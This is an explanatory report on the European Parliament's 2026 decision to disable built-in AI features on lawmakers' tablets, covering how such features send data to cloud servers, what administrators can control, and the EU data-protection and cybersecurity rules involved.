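# The European Parliament's 2026 decision to disable built-in AI features on lawmakers' devices

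## What did the European Parliament switch off, and why?

On 16 February 2026 the European Parliament told its members that it had disabled the built-in artificial intelligence (AI) features on the tablets it issues to them. Such features come with a device's operating system or standard apps, and typically include writing assistants, summarisers and virtual assistants. Some of them send the user's data to outside companies' servers. The Parliament's IT staff did not yet know how much data left the devices this way, and they preferred to keep the features off until they did.

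The Parliament announced the step in an internal email, whose text is public only through press reports. Politico saw the email, and most other outlets relied on Politico's report. Euractiv also cited an email from the Parliament, according to Charter 97's *European Parliament Has Disabled AI On MPs' Tablets* (2026), and its account matches Politico's on the main points.

### The Parliament and its devices

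The European Parliament is the directly elected assembly of the European Union. Its 720 members, called MEPs, amend and vote on EU laws, in most fields jointly with the Council, which is made up of national government ministers. MEPs approved changes to the EU's general law on AI by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the Parliament's press release *AI Act*.

In *iPads and iPhones*, the journalist Nielsen (2019) requested documents showing how many Apple devices the Parliament had handed out. The Parliament replied that it had supplied MEPs with tablets since December 2014, that every MEP now had one, and that about a fifth of its staff had a tablet, a smartphone or both. Directors and heads of unit qualified for this equipment by their post, while other staff had to show that they needed it. The tablets were part of a plan to move the institution off paper and let people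 open their documents anywhere.

This arrangement does not cover assistants who work for an MEP in the home country. Guezguez (2024) asked in *Rules and regulations pertaining to keeping office equipments for local assistants* what happens to their computers when a contract ends, and the Parliament replied that it does not give local assistants any IT devices.

A good deal of unpublished material passes through the devices, including draft legislation, confidential correspondence and internal deliberations, according to The Next Web's *The European Parliament pulls back AI from its own devices* (2026). DigiconAsia's *EU Parliament mandates disablement of AI features on devices of lawmakers* (2026) also mentions data about constituents. Some of this material stays on a device for years. Nielsen (2019), in another request for documents, *Members keeping mobile devices*, cited the head of the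 Parliament's IT department on a plan to let MEPs pay to keep old devices "with important data stored on them".

The tablets are managed devices, so the Parliament's IT department can control their settings remotely and turn a function off for all users. It controls other software in a similar way. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026), which enforces data protection law within the EU's institutions, reports in a notice on Microsoft 365 that the department has blocked the sharing of diagnostic data, such as error reports and device configuration details, with Microsoft and other outside parties. The department collects some of these records for its own support work and keeps them in the Parliament's data centres.

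With on-device processing, the AI model runs on the phone, tablet or laptop, so the text it processes need not leave the device. The EDPS's *TechSonar 2025* (2024) lists shorter delays and more control over the data as the aims of this design. With cloud processing, the device sends the user's data to the servers of the company that runs the feature, called the service provider. The model runs on those servers, which send back the result.

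### The email of 16 February

The email came from the e-MEP support desk, according to DigiconAsia. The Parliament refers MEPs' assistants to this desk for questions about Parliament-issued equipment. Neowin's *EU Parliament bans AI use on government work devices* reports that the email went to lawmakers and their staff.

The Parliament disabled the features after recommendations from its cybersecurity and data protection teams, according to CADE's *European Parliament disables AI features on lawmakers’ tablets over data security concerns*. Charter 97, citing Euractiv, also reports that cybersecurity and privacy experts had reviewed the features beforehand.

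Cyber Daily's *EU Parliament prohibits AI features on lawmaker devices to mitigate cyber risk* (2026) quotes the email most fully. The support desk wrote that some of the features "use cloud services to carry out tasks that could be handled locally". The desk thus objected to unnecessary transfers of data, such as a tablet sending a document to a company's server for a summary that the tablet might be able to produce itself.

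The desk added that the features were still changing and appearing on more devices, and that "the full extent of data shared with service providers is still being assessed". Until that was clear, it wrote, "it is considered safer to keep such features disabled".

These passages contain nearly all of the reasoning that reporters have quoted word for word. In them the desk accuses no company of mishandling data, names no product and sets no date for restoring the features. Many outlets make a stronger claim, that the IT department could not guarantee the security of the data. Cyber Daily, The Next Web and TechRadar's *EU Parliament bans AI use on government work devices* use that wording or something close to it, but always as a paraphrase. The two versions are compatible, since a department that does not know what data go out can hardly vouch for their safety. But a reader could take "could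 not guarantee" as a verdict on the service providers' security, when the quoted words show only that the Parliament had not finished finding out what the providers received.

Other paraphrases depart a little further from the text. Cyber Daily gives ChatGPT's servers as an example of a place where data would be unsafe, although ChatGPT is a third-party AI app that users install or open themselves, not a built-in feature. DigiconAsia says the support desk warned that some tools send data out "automatically", a word that does not appear in the quoted sentences.

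### Which features went off and which stayed on

An EU official listed the features that the Parliament had disabled, according to Cyber Daily. There were four kinds:

- writing assistants, which draft or rewrite text;
- tools that summarise text;
- "enhanced" virtual assistants, the AI-based versions of the helpers that take a user's spoken or typed requests;
- tools that summarise web pages.

It is not certain that this list was also in the email, but CADE and Digital Watch's *Parliament halts built-in AI tools on tablets and other devices* both attribute a similar one to it. The lists are similar enough that it matters little who supplied them.

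Email, calendars, documents and other everyday apps continued to work, as did most third-party AI apps. Digital Watch reported that these AI apps "remain available", but also wrote in *AI features disabled on MEP tablets amid European Parliament security concerns* that they were "mostly unaffected", without explaining the exceptions. TechRadar reported that the Parliament had cut access to "generative AI tools" in general, but more detailed accounts contradict this.

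According to those accounts, an MEP who lost the tablet's built-in writing assistant could still paste text into ChatGPT. The Parliament has tried to deal with that practice in other ways, including the EPGenAI Hub, its own AI platform, which it was testing in July, according to The Next Web's *The European Parliament is building its own AI* (2026).

It is unclear whether the rule covers AI features inside apps. According to ITdaily's *European Parliament blocks AI tools on staff mobile devices*, it covers only AI that manufacturers build into the devices, and staff may still use AI that forms part of an application such as an email or calendar program. The other outlets report that email and calendar apps still work, but not whether the AI functions inside them do. On ITdaily's account, an email app's own button for summarising long threads would still work. The official's list, which includes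 summarisers without any such exception, suggests that it may not.

The support desk also gave advice about devices that the Parliament does not control. It asked recipients to "consider applying similar precautions" on their private phones and tablets, in the words quoted by TechRadar, especially where they used these for work. In practice this meant several things:

- checking the AI settings and turning off features they did not need;
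- limiting the permissions they gave to apps;
- keeping work emails, documents and internal information away from AI features that "scan or analyze content", a phrase that The Next Web quoted;
- taking care with third-party AI apps and not granting them broad access to data, according to Spotmedia's *European Parliament blocks AI functions on official devices used by MEPs*.

All of this was advice. The IT department can change settings on a tablet it manages, but it has to rely on an MEP's cooperation when the same email account is open on the MEP's own phone. Local assistants are an even harder case, since the Parliament did not supply the devices they use for work.

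### Where the accounts differ

Reports differ on which devices the Parliament changed. CADE and Digital Watch mention only tablets, as did Euractiv, according to Charter 97. The Next Web, DigiconAsia and ITdaily include smartphones. Computing's *European Parliament switches off AI features over data fears* gives the broadest description, "corporate laptops, tablets and other equipment".

Spotmedia's report helps to explain the difference. It mentions only tablets when describing the email, and phones appear later, in its account of the affected functions and the remarks of an unnamed European official. Under the equipment rules the Parliament described to Nielsen in 2019, each MEP received a tablet, while certain assistants and staff received smartphones. If that was still the practice in 2026, an email written mainly for MEPs would naturally refer to tablets, even if the IT department had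 also changed the phones.

The Parliament therefore almost certainly disabled the AI features on tablets, and probably on phones. Only Computing mentions laptops, and it drew on the same Politico report as outlets that do not mention them.

The United States' role in the decision is less clear. Many of the companies that run AI features are American, and the US CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data that these companies hold. Digital Watch mentions the Act as part of a wider European debate about dependence on foreign technology. Computing adds that the US Department of Homeland Security had recently sent technology companies hundreds of subpoenas for information about critics of the Trump administration, and that Meta, Google and Reddit had reportedly complied in several cases. Neither outlet attributes these points to the email.

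DigiconAsia goes further, reporting that "officials" emphasised the fear of foreign access and giving the CLOUD Act as an example of the laws in question. It also reports that the Parliament's staff do not believe current AI tools meet the requirements for sending personal data abroad under the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law. It neither names nor quotes any official. The reference to the GDPR is also slightly inaccurate, because the EU's institutions follow their own parallel law, the EUDPR. None of the quoted sentences from the email mentions the CLOUD Act, the United States or any other country. Officials may well have worried about foreign access, but the published evidence does not show that it was a reason for the decision.

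TechRadar asks whether the Parliament wanted to loosen its ties to American technology, but offers no evidence that the IT department had this in mind. A group of MEPs had already called on the Parliament in November 2025 to replace Microsoft's software with a European alternative, Spotmedia notes.

Reporters also gave examples of data loss from elsewhere. Cyber Daily described a former contractor of a state agency in New South Wales, Australia, who uploaded a spreadsheet of more than 12,000 rows to ChatGPT and may have exposed the details of up to 3,000 people. Neowin cited the acting director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, who uploaded documents marked for official use only to the public version of ChatGPT. The Parliament's switch-off would not have stopped either upload, because it covered features that came with the device and both people chose to use a third-party app. ITdaily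 mentioned a theft of staff data that same month through a flaw in Ivanti EPMM, a program organisations use to manage mobile devices, but did not connect it to the decision.

"Disabled", the support desk's word, describes what the Parliament did in February 2026 better than "banned". TechRadar and Neowin both announced in headlines that the Parliament "bans AI use" on work devices, but their articles describe only the switching off of built-in features, and TechRadar adds that this is "for now". Officials called the restrictions temporary and targeted, according to Computing, and The Next Web noted that the Parliament had stopped short of a full ban on AI. The Parliament had gone further with TikTok in 2023, when it barred the whole app from staff devices.

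### What the Parliament did not disclose

When Politico asked which built-in features the Parliament had disabled and which operating systems its devices run, the press service declined to answer. It said the Parliament constantly monitors cybersecurity threats and quickly acts against them, but that it would not discuss the details because of their "sensitive nature", Cyber Daily reported. The press service did not name the device makers either, according to The Next Web.

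The official's list only partly fills the gap because it names types of functions but no products. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which companies would have received the data. They also cannot check the desk's central point, that the devices could have done some of the work themselves, because that depends on the specific feature and tablet model.

The inventory that the Parliament gave to Nielsen in 2019 listed 3,373 iPads and 2,398 iPhones acquired since 2014. He had asked only about Apple devices, so the figures do not show whether the Parliament also bought from other makers. The Parliament told him that it could renew members' equipment halfway through a term and replace staff devices after three years. Most of those tablets will therefore have been replaced well before 2026, and not necessarily with Apple devices.

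None of the reports mentions a leak through the disabled features. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that sorts news about AI into incidents, where harm has occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could. *European Parliament Disables AI Functions on Lawmakers' Devices Over Security Concerns* (2026), an entry in that monitor, classes the switch-off as a response to a hazard and notes that nobody had reported harm. The entry is labelled as AI-written and summarises news coverage. It is evidence that no leak had become public, but it cannot rule out one that the Parliament kept secret or never noticed.

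According to Computing, the features were to stay off until the IT department had worked out what information they share and whether the devices could do all the processing themselves. No coverage up to early November 2026 mentions that the department has finished this work or turned anything back on. In July, The Next Web described the switch-off of AI on MEPs' tablets as one of the Parliament's steps towards digital independence. Stanciuc (2026) also mentioned it on 5 November in *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking*. Both articles mention the measure only in passing, and neither reports that anyone had asked the Parliament about its current status. The features are probably still off, but this is inferred from the lack of news to the contrary.

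## How does a built-in AI feature send data off a device?

If an MEP asks an assistant on a work tablet to summarise a confidential email, the software combines the email with an instruction, and often with other information about the user. It then processes the request on the device or in the cloud. Either way, the MEP sees a short summary, usually with no sign of where the email was processed.

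The Parliament has never named the systems on its devices, so the products of Apple, Google, Samsung and Microsoft are only examples of what its IT department may have had to assess. The companies differ widely in what data they send off the device, what they keep and how much control they give an employer.

### What the assistant collects

A prompt is the text that a language model receives. An assistant summarizing an email has to include the email itself in the prompt. Many assistants also add context, because the model otherwise has no information about the user's work.

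Microsoft says Copilot, its assistant for programs such as Word and Outlook, can draw on sources including emails, files, chats, meetings, people and projects. Copilot finds this material through Microsoft Graph, the service that connects an organisation's mail, calendars and documents, and adds it to the prompt. Microsoft says Copilot retrieves only what the user already has permission to open, but for an MEP that includes years of correspondence. A question about one email on a fisheries law could also pull in an earlier exchange with a national ministry and a draft amendment.

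Apple's features use information from across the device's apps, such as upcoming calendar events. Apple says that the software selects the data the model needs for the task, and that the company does not need access to that data.

The app for Gemini, Google's assistant, can collect the content of the screen, the address of an open web page and data from apps the user has connected. On phones it may also collect contacts and call and message records, depending on the permissions the user has given. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) gives an example almost identical to the MEP's request, in which Google processes personal data about other people to summarise an email from a named contact. The sender has no say in this. Google also warns that Gemini may start by accident, for instance after a noise like "Hey Google", and that it treats the sound it then picks up as a normal request.

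### Why makers use the cloud

A language model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that its developers adjust during training. The device has to hold these in its working memory while the model runs, and a simple formula gives the space they need:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers often shrink a model by storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16, which makes it somewhat less accurate. At 4 bits, a model with 3 billion parameters takes up about 1.5 gigabytes (GB), and one with 70 billion takes up about 35 GB. Phones and tablets commonly have 8 to 16 GB of working memory, which the operating system and open apps also need, so they have room for the smaller model but not the larger one.

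Storage does not solve the problem, even if a phone has several hundred gigabytes of it, because it is much slower than working memory. A model of the usual design has to read nearly all its parameters for every word or part of a word it produces. If a device could read 60 GB per second from its working memory, the small model could produce at most 40 words or parts of words a second, and the large one fewer than two, even if it fitted. The prompt also needs memory, and a long email thread needs more than a two-line notification.

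Makers give similar reasons. Google says in *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) that on-device processing was once the way to protect sensitive material, such as encrypted messages and screen content, but that newer assistants need the power of larger models. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple lists complex reasoning and the use of other software tools among its most demanding tasks. Summarising one email is much easier than either, so the size of the largest models does not by itself explain why a tablet would send the email elsewhere to be summarised.

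### Which route the email takes

Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features in Apple's operating systems, runs many of its models entirely on the device, according to an Apple privacy notice of September 2026. When a task needs more computing power, the software may send it to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system for AI. For example, software on the device identifies urgent notifications, but a user's description of an image goes to the server, which generates the picture.

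Administrators wanted a full list of which features use the server, and Apple had not published a clear one. An administrator called boberito (2025) described how to work it out in *From Smart to Smarter*, a post on the forum of Jamf, which makes software for managing Apple devices. The method was to use each feature in turn while watching the device's logs and its connections to Apple's servers. The log entry for proofreading included a model with "3b" in its name, which normally stands for 3 billion parameters, while the entry for summarising text included a "server" model.

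In these tests, the device also rewrote text, changed its tone and summarised notifications locally, but it sent text to Apple's servers to extract key points or turn the text into a list or table. If an MEP had used the tablet to proofread a reply, the reply would therefore have stayed on the tablet, but asking for a summary of the original email would have sent that email to Apple's servers.

Four months later, boberito (2025) followed up in *IQ Check* by examining a diagnostic file that lists the models available to each feature. Almost every feature had a mix of local and server models. Suggested replies, which had stayed on the device in the earlier tests, could also use the server under some conditions. Tests like those can prove that a feature uses the cloud but not that it never does.

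Samsung's *How to Tell On-Device and Cloud Galaxy AI Features Apart* (2026) roughly divides the features, listing translation as an on-device function and summary generation as a cloud function. The MEP's request would therefore go to a server on a Samsung device too.

Copilot offers hardly any choice about whether data leave the device, because its language model runs in a data centre. Copilot sends the prompt there, puts the answer through security and compliance checks, and returns it to the app. Microsoft promises to store and process European customers' data within an "EU Data Boundary", but a setting called flex routing allows exceptions at busy times. According to Microsoft, if an organisation leaves this setting on, the model may process requests in the United States, Canada or Australia. The stored data remain in the EU, apart from limited records in which Microsoft has replaced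 the identifying details.

### What happens on the server

Encryption protects the email on its way to the data centre but, as TechRadar pointed out in an article on flex routing, the server has to decrypt the email before a model can summarise it.

In an ordinary cloud service, the operator controls the software on the server and could in principle change it to copy the customer's data. The customer relies on a contract and the operator's internal rules to prevent this. Copilot works broadly this way. Microsoft commits to acting as a data processor, which means it may use the customer's data only as the customer instructs. If Copilot searches the web, it sends a few words drawn from the prompt to Microsoft's Bing search engine. The EU Data Boundary does not apply there, and Microsoft decides for itself how to handle those words.

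Apple designed Private Cloud Compute so that customers would not have to rely on promises alone. It sets five requirements for the system:

- the server keeps no data once it has answered;
- technical measures, and not just company policy, enforce the protections;
- no member of staff has special access to a running server;
- an attacker cannot single out the requests of one particular user;
- outside researchers can check the software.

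The last requirement depends on a technique called attestation. Before the tablet sends the email, the server must supply a record of the software it is running, signed by hardware built into the server. If the record matches a version Apple has approved, the tablet encrypts the email so that only an approved server can open it. Otherwise, it sends nothing. Apple also publishes the programs so that researchers can look for a hidden function that stores or forwards requests. An altered program would produce a different record, and the tablet would reject it.

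Until June 2026 the system ran only in Apple's data centres, on Apple's chips. Apple then announced that it would also use Google's data centres, with processors from Nvidia and Intel, for its most demanding tasks. Apple still controls the software and keeps a permanent register of the Google machines it may use. It said the new servers would gain the full set of protections gradually, over a preview period that summer. A simple email summary would probably stay on Apple's hardware, since Apple reserves the Google servers for harder tasks.

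Google introduced a comparable system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. A separate server first checks the user's device and issues an anonymous token, so the request does not carry the user's identity. The request then passes through a relay run by another company to hide the device's internet address. The device opens an encrypted connection to Google's first server, and the two verify each other's software. That server passes the data over further encrypted connections to the machines that run the model. When the session ends, the system discards the data.

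Google gave outsiders less to inspect at the launch than Apple does. It published a digital fingerprint of each program, which changes if anyone alters the program but does not reveal what the program does. Google planned to let experts examine the attestation records in a later release. For the first release, it relied on a review by the security company NCC Group (2025). Ten consultants spent 100 working days on the review, but they did not examine the phone apps or the protected computing platform, based on AMD's chips, that runs part of the system.

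The consultants found a weakness in the relay that could, under certain conditions, reveal who had sent a request, The Hacker News (2025) reported. Google considered the risk low because so many people use the system that it would be hard to single out one person. The flaw concerned users' identities, not the content of their requests, but a sender's identity can matter when the sender is a politician.

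Private AI Compute also covered very little at first. TechInformed named two early uses, suggestions on Google's Pixel 10 phones and summaries in its voice recorder. Email summaries in the ordinary Gemini app fall under that app's privacy notice, which lets Google do much more with the text.

### What remains afterwards

The main differences between the companies appear after the MEP has read the summary.

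| System | What the company keeps | Who may read it | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Approximate size of the request and answer, feature used, time taken | Nobody but the user can read the email, by design | Only general trends, from users who share analytics |
| Google's Gemini app, personal account | The chat, for 18 months by default | Human reviewers read some chats | Yes, unless the user turns off the "Keep activity" setting |
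| Microsoft Copilot, work account | The prompt and the answer | The employer's administrators | Not for foundation models |

Google's reviewers include staff of outside companies. Google separates chats from the user's account before sending them to these companies, but that does not remove names from the text of an email. Google keeps chats that reviewers have read for up to three years, even if the user deletes the original. Turning off "Keep activity" shortens normal storage to 72 hours and stops Google from using future chats for training, unless the user sends feedback. Reviewers may still look at chats for safety reasons. Google asks users not to enter confidential information that they would not want a reviewer to see. Work accounts may have different terms.

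According to Samsung's *Data processing for Galaxy AI* (2025), a guide for administrators, Samsung does not use data that a feature processes on the device for training, but it may use data for training if the feature uses the cloud.

With Copilot, the employer can read more than anyone else. Administrators can search the prompts and answers and decide how long to keep them, according to *Microsoft details what Copilot can access and retain*, a Collab365 Spaces summary of the rules as Microsoft updated them in August 2026. In a parliament, the IT service could therefore look up what an opposition member had asked about a confidential email, and any summary Copilot wrote would be a second copy of the email's main points.

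Apple devices can keep a report of the requests they send to Private Cloud Compute, so that users can see what was sent. boberito found that this report contained the entire text of a summarised message. If the sender had encrypted the email, that encryption did not protect the copy in the report, although exporting the report required the device's passcode. An administrator can forbid these reports, but the user then loses the best available record of what left the device.

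### What an IT department can control

An organisation that manages its own devices can turn off most of these features, but it has much less power to keep a feature on and make it run only on the device.

Apple gives administrators many separate switches for turning off AI features. *IntelligenceSettings*, a technical page for administrators, describes those available from version 26.4 of Apple's operating systems. They include switches for email summaries, suggested replies, web page summaries, transcripts in the Notes app and Writing Tools (proofreading and rewriting). These match several items on the official's list of what the Parliament disabled. The switches work only on "supervised" devices, which the organisation fully controls, so an IT department could not use them on an MEP's private phone.

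Two further settings make dictation and translation run only on the device. Apple offers no such setting for summaries or writing tools. An administrator asked about this in June 2026 in the Apple Developer Forums thread *Apple Intelligence Management*. An Apple product manager confirmed that there is no way to allow only the on-device features and suggested turning off individual features that might use the cloud.

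That approach has gaps. boberito noted that administrators could not block the summaries in one set of tools without also blocking its proofreading, which stayed on the device. A few features that used the server had no switch at the time, including one that makes films from a user's photos. Administrators could block the addresses of Apple's servers on the network, but boberito considered this messy.

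Samsung's "Allow process data only on device" setting lets an administrator stop all features of Galaxy AI, Samsung's own set of AI tools, from using the cloud. Administrators can also block the features individually or all together. With the on-device setting on, some functions disappear because the device is not powerful enough to run them, according to SlashGear's *Samsung Users*. Samsung classes summary generation as a cloud function, so the MEP would probably get no summary.

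The setting also does not apply to Google's AI features on the same device, according to Android Central's *Every Android flagship should steal this AI feature*. An MEP could still send the email to Gemini, and an administrator who had read only Samsung's guide might not realise it.

For Android in general, Bayton's *How do I manage generative AI apps and features on managed devices?* lists five separate channels:

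- apps from Google's store;
- AI websites;
- assistants that read the screen;
- AI services on the device;
- features that the manufacturer has added.

An administrator has to deal with each way an AI feature can send data off a device. Google's *Gemini for work on Android* describes how to remove the Gemini app, block its website and stop assistants from reading the screen. An administrator can also disable AICore, Android's service for on-device AI, but that would remove the local models and leave the cloud apps in place.

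Some organisations therefore use lists of forbidden apps. STIG Viewer's *Google Android 16 COPE Security Technical Implementation Guide* (2026) reproduces a US defence rule requiring administrators to check that no approved AI app processes device data in the cloud, and it names Gemini. The check is useful only if someone knows how each app works.

Copilot's administrators cannot move the language model onto a tablet, but they can influence where it runs. For example, if they opt out of flex routing, Microsoft promises to run the model inside the EU Data Boundary even at busy times.

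### Could the tablet have done the work?

The support desk's main objection was that some features used the cloud for tasks that "could be handled locally". Evidence from Apple's products supports this, at least for short texts. As of December 2025, Apple's privacy notice said that models on the device produced the short preview summaries of emails shown in the inbox. Yet boberito had found that the device contacted Apple's servers when a user asked for a summary. The device could therefore summarise an email in some form by itself, but it still sent the text away for a fuller version.

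Some of the tasks that "could be handled locally" may be done less well that way. A message preview only needs to give the gist, but an MEP who asks for a summary of a long exchange about an amendment also needs the conditions and exceptions. An on-device model with 3 billion parameters is more likely to miss one of these than a much larger model.

Whether a feature sends data off a device also depends on the hardware. An older tablet may have too little memory to run even a small model, so a feature that works locally on a new device would need the cloud or would not work at all. The desk's statement is therefore plausible for the Parliament's tablets, but unconfirmed.

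Even if the desk was right, it might not have been able to act on the distinction. If the tablets were iPads, the IT department could not have limited summaries to those produced on the device. It could only have allowed summaries, including those from Apple's servers, or turned them off. On Samsung tablets, it could have restricted processing to the device, though not for Google's features.

### What outsiders cannot check

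An IT department can see when a tablet contacts a company's server, and in Apple's case it can read the text of the request. It cannot see what happens on the server, so customers mostly have to rely on the company's documents and auditors to learn whether it really deletes an email after answering, or how many people have access to a stored chat. Apple reduces this uncertainty by publishing software that researchers can check for code that would keep the data, but most organisations would still be relying on someone else's inspection.

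Apple has also reserved the option of letting Private Cloud Compute store some user data for a limited time, according to a passage from its documentation quoted by the administrator boberito. The server would encrypt the data and delete its copy of the key, so it could read the data again only when the user's device sent the key with a new request. The administrator worried that some organisations' rules on where data may be kept might still apply to the encrypted data.

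Updates are harder to deal with because they can make a correct assessment out of date. In December 2025 boberito counted Image Playground, Apple's image generator, among the few features that seemed to work entirely on the device. By September 2026 Apple was using it in its notice as the example of a feature that sends requests to the server, and had removed the statement that devices summarise emails for the inbox by themselves. Apple may just have chosen a different example, but an administrator could no longer rely on the notice to show that those summaries are made on the device.

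New features do not reach every device. Apple announced in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that a new version of its voice assistant would come to Macs in the EU, but not to iPhones or iPads with that year's software. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large technology platforms. An MEP with an iPad and a Mac would have two different versions of the assistant, and an IT department would have to assess both.

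In 2024, Microsoft wrote without qualification that EU traffic "stays within the EU Data Boundary". Under flex routing, a 2026 change to Copilot, a setting determines whether traffic can leave that boundary. Microsoft allowed it to leave by default for European customers who joined after 25 March 2026.

Microsoft made a similar change for models from the AI company Anthropic. At the start of the year, these were off by default for customers within the boundary, according to Microsoft. For new European customers after 25 March, they were on by default in Excel and PowerPoint, with Word to follow. Microsoft states that the processing takes place outside the boundary, and Directions on Microsoft (2026) reported that much of it happens in the United States. The setting does not cover emails in Outlook, but if an MEP pasted a confidential email into a Word document, its text could be processed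 outside the boundary.

In July, Microsoft also gave administrators two weeks' notice that Copilot would be able to use models on OpenAI's own servers, as well as those Microsoft runs itself (*OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor*, 2026). The setting was off on 9 July, but Microsoft would turn it on for eligible customers on 24 July unless an administrator objected.

All of this happened after the Parliament's email, so it cannot have influenced the decision, but it confirms the desk's remark that the features were still evolving. If the department had finished its assessment in February, it would have had to redo parts of it by the summer.

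### A failure with confidential email

Early in 2026, a fault in Copilot affected the kind of email in the MEP's request. Organisations can label a message "confidential" and set rules that stop Copilot from processing it. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that Copilot Chat summarised such emails anyway, and that the problem was first noticed on 21 January.

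An error in Copilot's code caused it to ignore the labels on confidential emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders, according to Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards*. Copilot still followed the labels in the inbox, but the contents of inbox messages could be exposed anyway, because a sent reply often contains the message it answers. Microsoft corrected the error with a configuration update, according to CPO Magazine's *Bug in Copilot AI Tool Creates Summaries of Confidential Emails*.

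Microsoft confirmed the fault on 18 February, two days after the Parliament's email, and said that nobody had seen information they were not already authorised to see, according to Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026). On that account, the fault did not show one person's mail to another.

But the labels were meant to keep certain texts away from the AI system altogether. An MEP's unfinished reply about a confidential file could have gone to the model even though the Parliament's rules prohibited it. There is no evidence that this happened at the Parliament, or that the fault played a part in its decision. Organisations that relied on the labels had to wait for Microsoft to repair them, while those that had turned Copilot off were not affected.

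## Which laws apply once the data leave the device?

When an MEP's tablet sends an email to a company's server to be summarized, the Parliament remains responsible for the personal data in the email. EU law sets conditions for passing such data on, and the Parliament must be able to prove that it has met them. If the company is American, it must also obey US law, which sometimes lets authorities demand data that the company stores in Europe.

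### What the EUDPR requires of the Parliament

The EUDPR protects information about identifiable living people. Even a routine email about fisheries contains some, such as the names of the sender and the people copied in, and whatever the writer mentions about them. The law does not protect secrets as such, so other rules have to protect a document that sets out a negotiating position but identifies nobody.

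*Regulation (EU) 2018/1725* (2018), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, places most duties on the controller, the body that decides why and how to use the data. For a feature on a managed device, this is most likely the Parliament, which supplies the device and decides whether the feature is available. The European Parliament (2019) has its own rules for applying the regulation, with articles on the controller, data security and records. It is less clear who the controller is for an MEP's letters to constituents. MEPs are not the Parliament's employees and decide for themselves whom to write to, so an MEP may be a separate controller for those letters under the GDPR.

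Under Article 26, the controller, here the Parliament, must take suitable technical and organisational measures and be able to demonstrate that it complies with the law. The Parliament therefore bears the burden of proof, and nobody else has to show that an email leaked.

Article 27 requires the controller to process, by default, only the data necessary for each purpose. The support desk raised a similar concern when it complained about needless use of the cloud. The Parliament could reply that the server produces better summaries, but it would have to support that claim.

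A company that handles data on the controller's behalf is a processor. Article 29 allows the Parliament to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees, and requires a written contract stating what data they handle, why and for how long. The processor must follow the Parliament's documented instructions and allow audits. It must also obtain authorisation for subcontractors and, if that authorisation is general, announce new ones so that the Parliament can object. Microsoft gave this kind of notice two weeks before Copilot could use OpenAI's servers. If a processor breaks the law by choosing its own purposes for the data, Article 29 makes it a controller for that use.

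Article 33 requires security that matches the risks, including unauthorised disclosure, and regular tests of whether that security works. Article 36 requires the institutions to keep electronic communications confidential. The Parliament must normally notify the EDPS of a data breach within 72 hours of learning about it.

The controller must carry out an impact assessment under Article 39 before starting any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. The article mentions new technologies in particular, and it always requires an assessment for large-scale use of sensitive data, such as information about health or political opinions, both of which are common in MEPs' mailboxes. The assessment must describe the processing, justify it, and set out the risks and the measures against them. If a high risk remains that the controller cannot reasonably reduce, it must consult the EDPS,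 which has eight weeks to reply and can take six more. The controller must also review the assessment when the risk changes, so any major update to an AI feature can require another review.

Articles 46 to 50 cover transfers outside the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. A transfer is simplest when the European Commission has found that the destination country protects personal data well enough, which is called an adequacy decision. Even then, the institution may transfer data only to carry out its own tasks. Without such a decision, it needs safeguards such as standard contract clauses, and people must have rights they can enforce in the destination country. Article 50 allows a few exceptions, including one for important reasons of public interest.

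An institution can break these rules through a feature that an outside company supplies. *L'arroseur arrosé* (Wery, 2025) describes a judgment against the Commission over a "sign in with Facebook" button that sent a visitor's data to the United States. The visitor had chosen to press the button, but the Commission had put it on the page, and the EU's General Court awarded the visitor €400. In a similar case, the EDPS reprimanded the Parliament in January 2022 over a website for booking coronavirus tests, which used cookies from Google and the payment company Stripe. The Parliament had been unable to document how it protected the data that these cookies sent to the United States.

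### The cybersecurity law and the AI Act

Regulation (EU, Euratom) 2023/2841 sets cybersecurity rules for the EU's institutions. It covers their systems whether or not the information in them is personal, so it also protects documents that name nobody, such as a negotiating position. Each institution had to set up a framework for managing cyber risks by 8 April 2025 and take protective measures by 8 September 2025. These measures must address the use of cloud services and the security of suppliers, among other things.

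The regulation also required the institutions' senior management to approve a cybersecurity plan by 8 January 2026, less than six weeks before the Parliament's email. The timing may be a coincidence, since the published passages of the email do not mention the regulation.

The same law governs CERT-EU, the institutions' shared cybersecurity service. CERT-EU collects information about threats, advises the institutions and helps them respond to attacks. An institution must send it an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. CERT-EU can urge an institution to take emergency measures, but each institution runs its own systems, so the decision about the tablets was the Parliament's to make.

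The AI Act has little to do with the decision. It regulates AI mainly according to how it is used. It bans a few practices, sets strict rules for "high-risk" uses such as sorting job applications, and requires developers of general-purpose models to document them. Summarising an email is not on the high-risk list. The Act also leaves data protection law in force, so a feature that complies with the Act can still break the EUDPR. The EDPS supervises the institutions under both laws and calls itself the EU's "independent data protection and AI authority".

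### The Commission's Microsoft 365 case

The EDPS has applied these duties most thoroughly in a case against the European Commission, the EU's executive, over its use of Microsoft 365, the package that includes Word, Outlook and Teams. The EDPS opened its investigation in May 2021 and issued its decision on 8 March 2024. The annex to the EDPS's *European Commission's use of Microsoft 365 infringes data protection law* (2024) lists the infringements, which fall into three groups.

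- **Purposes.** The Commission's 2021 licensing agreement with Microsoft Ireland did not make clear enough which types of data Microsoft could collect for which purposes. The Commission had also failed to ensure that Microsoft acted only on its documented instructions, or to assess whether it needed to pass the data to Microsoft at all, even within Europe.
- **Transfers.** The Commission had not established which data would go to which recipients in which countries, and why.
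- **Disclosures.** The Commission had not examined the laws of all the countries to which the data might go. It had also not ensured that only EU or national law could prevent Microsoft from telling it about a demand for data processed in Europe.

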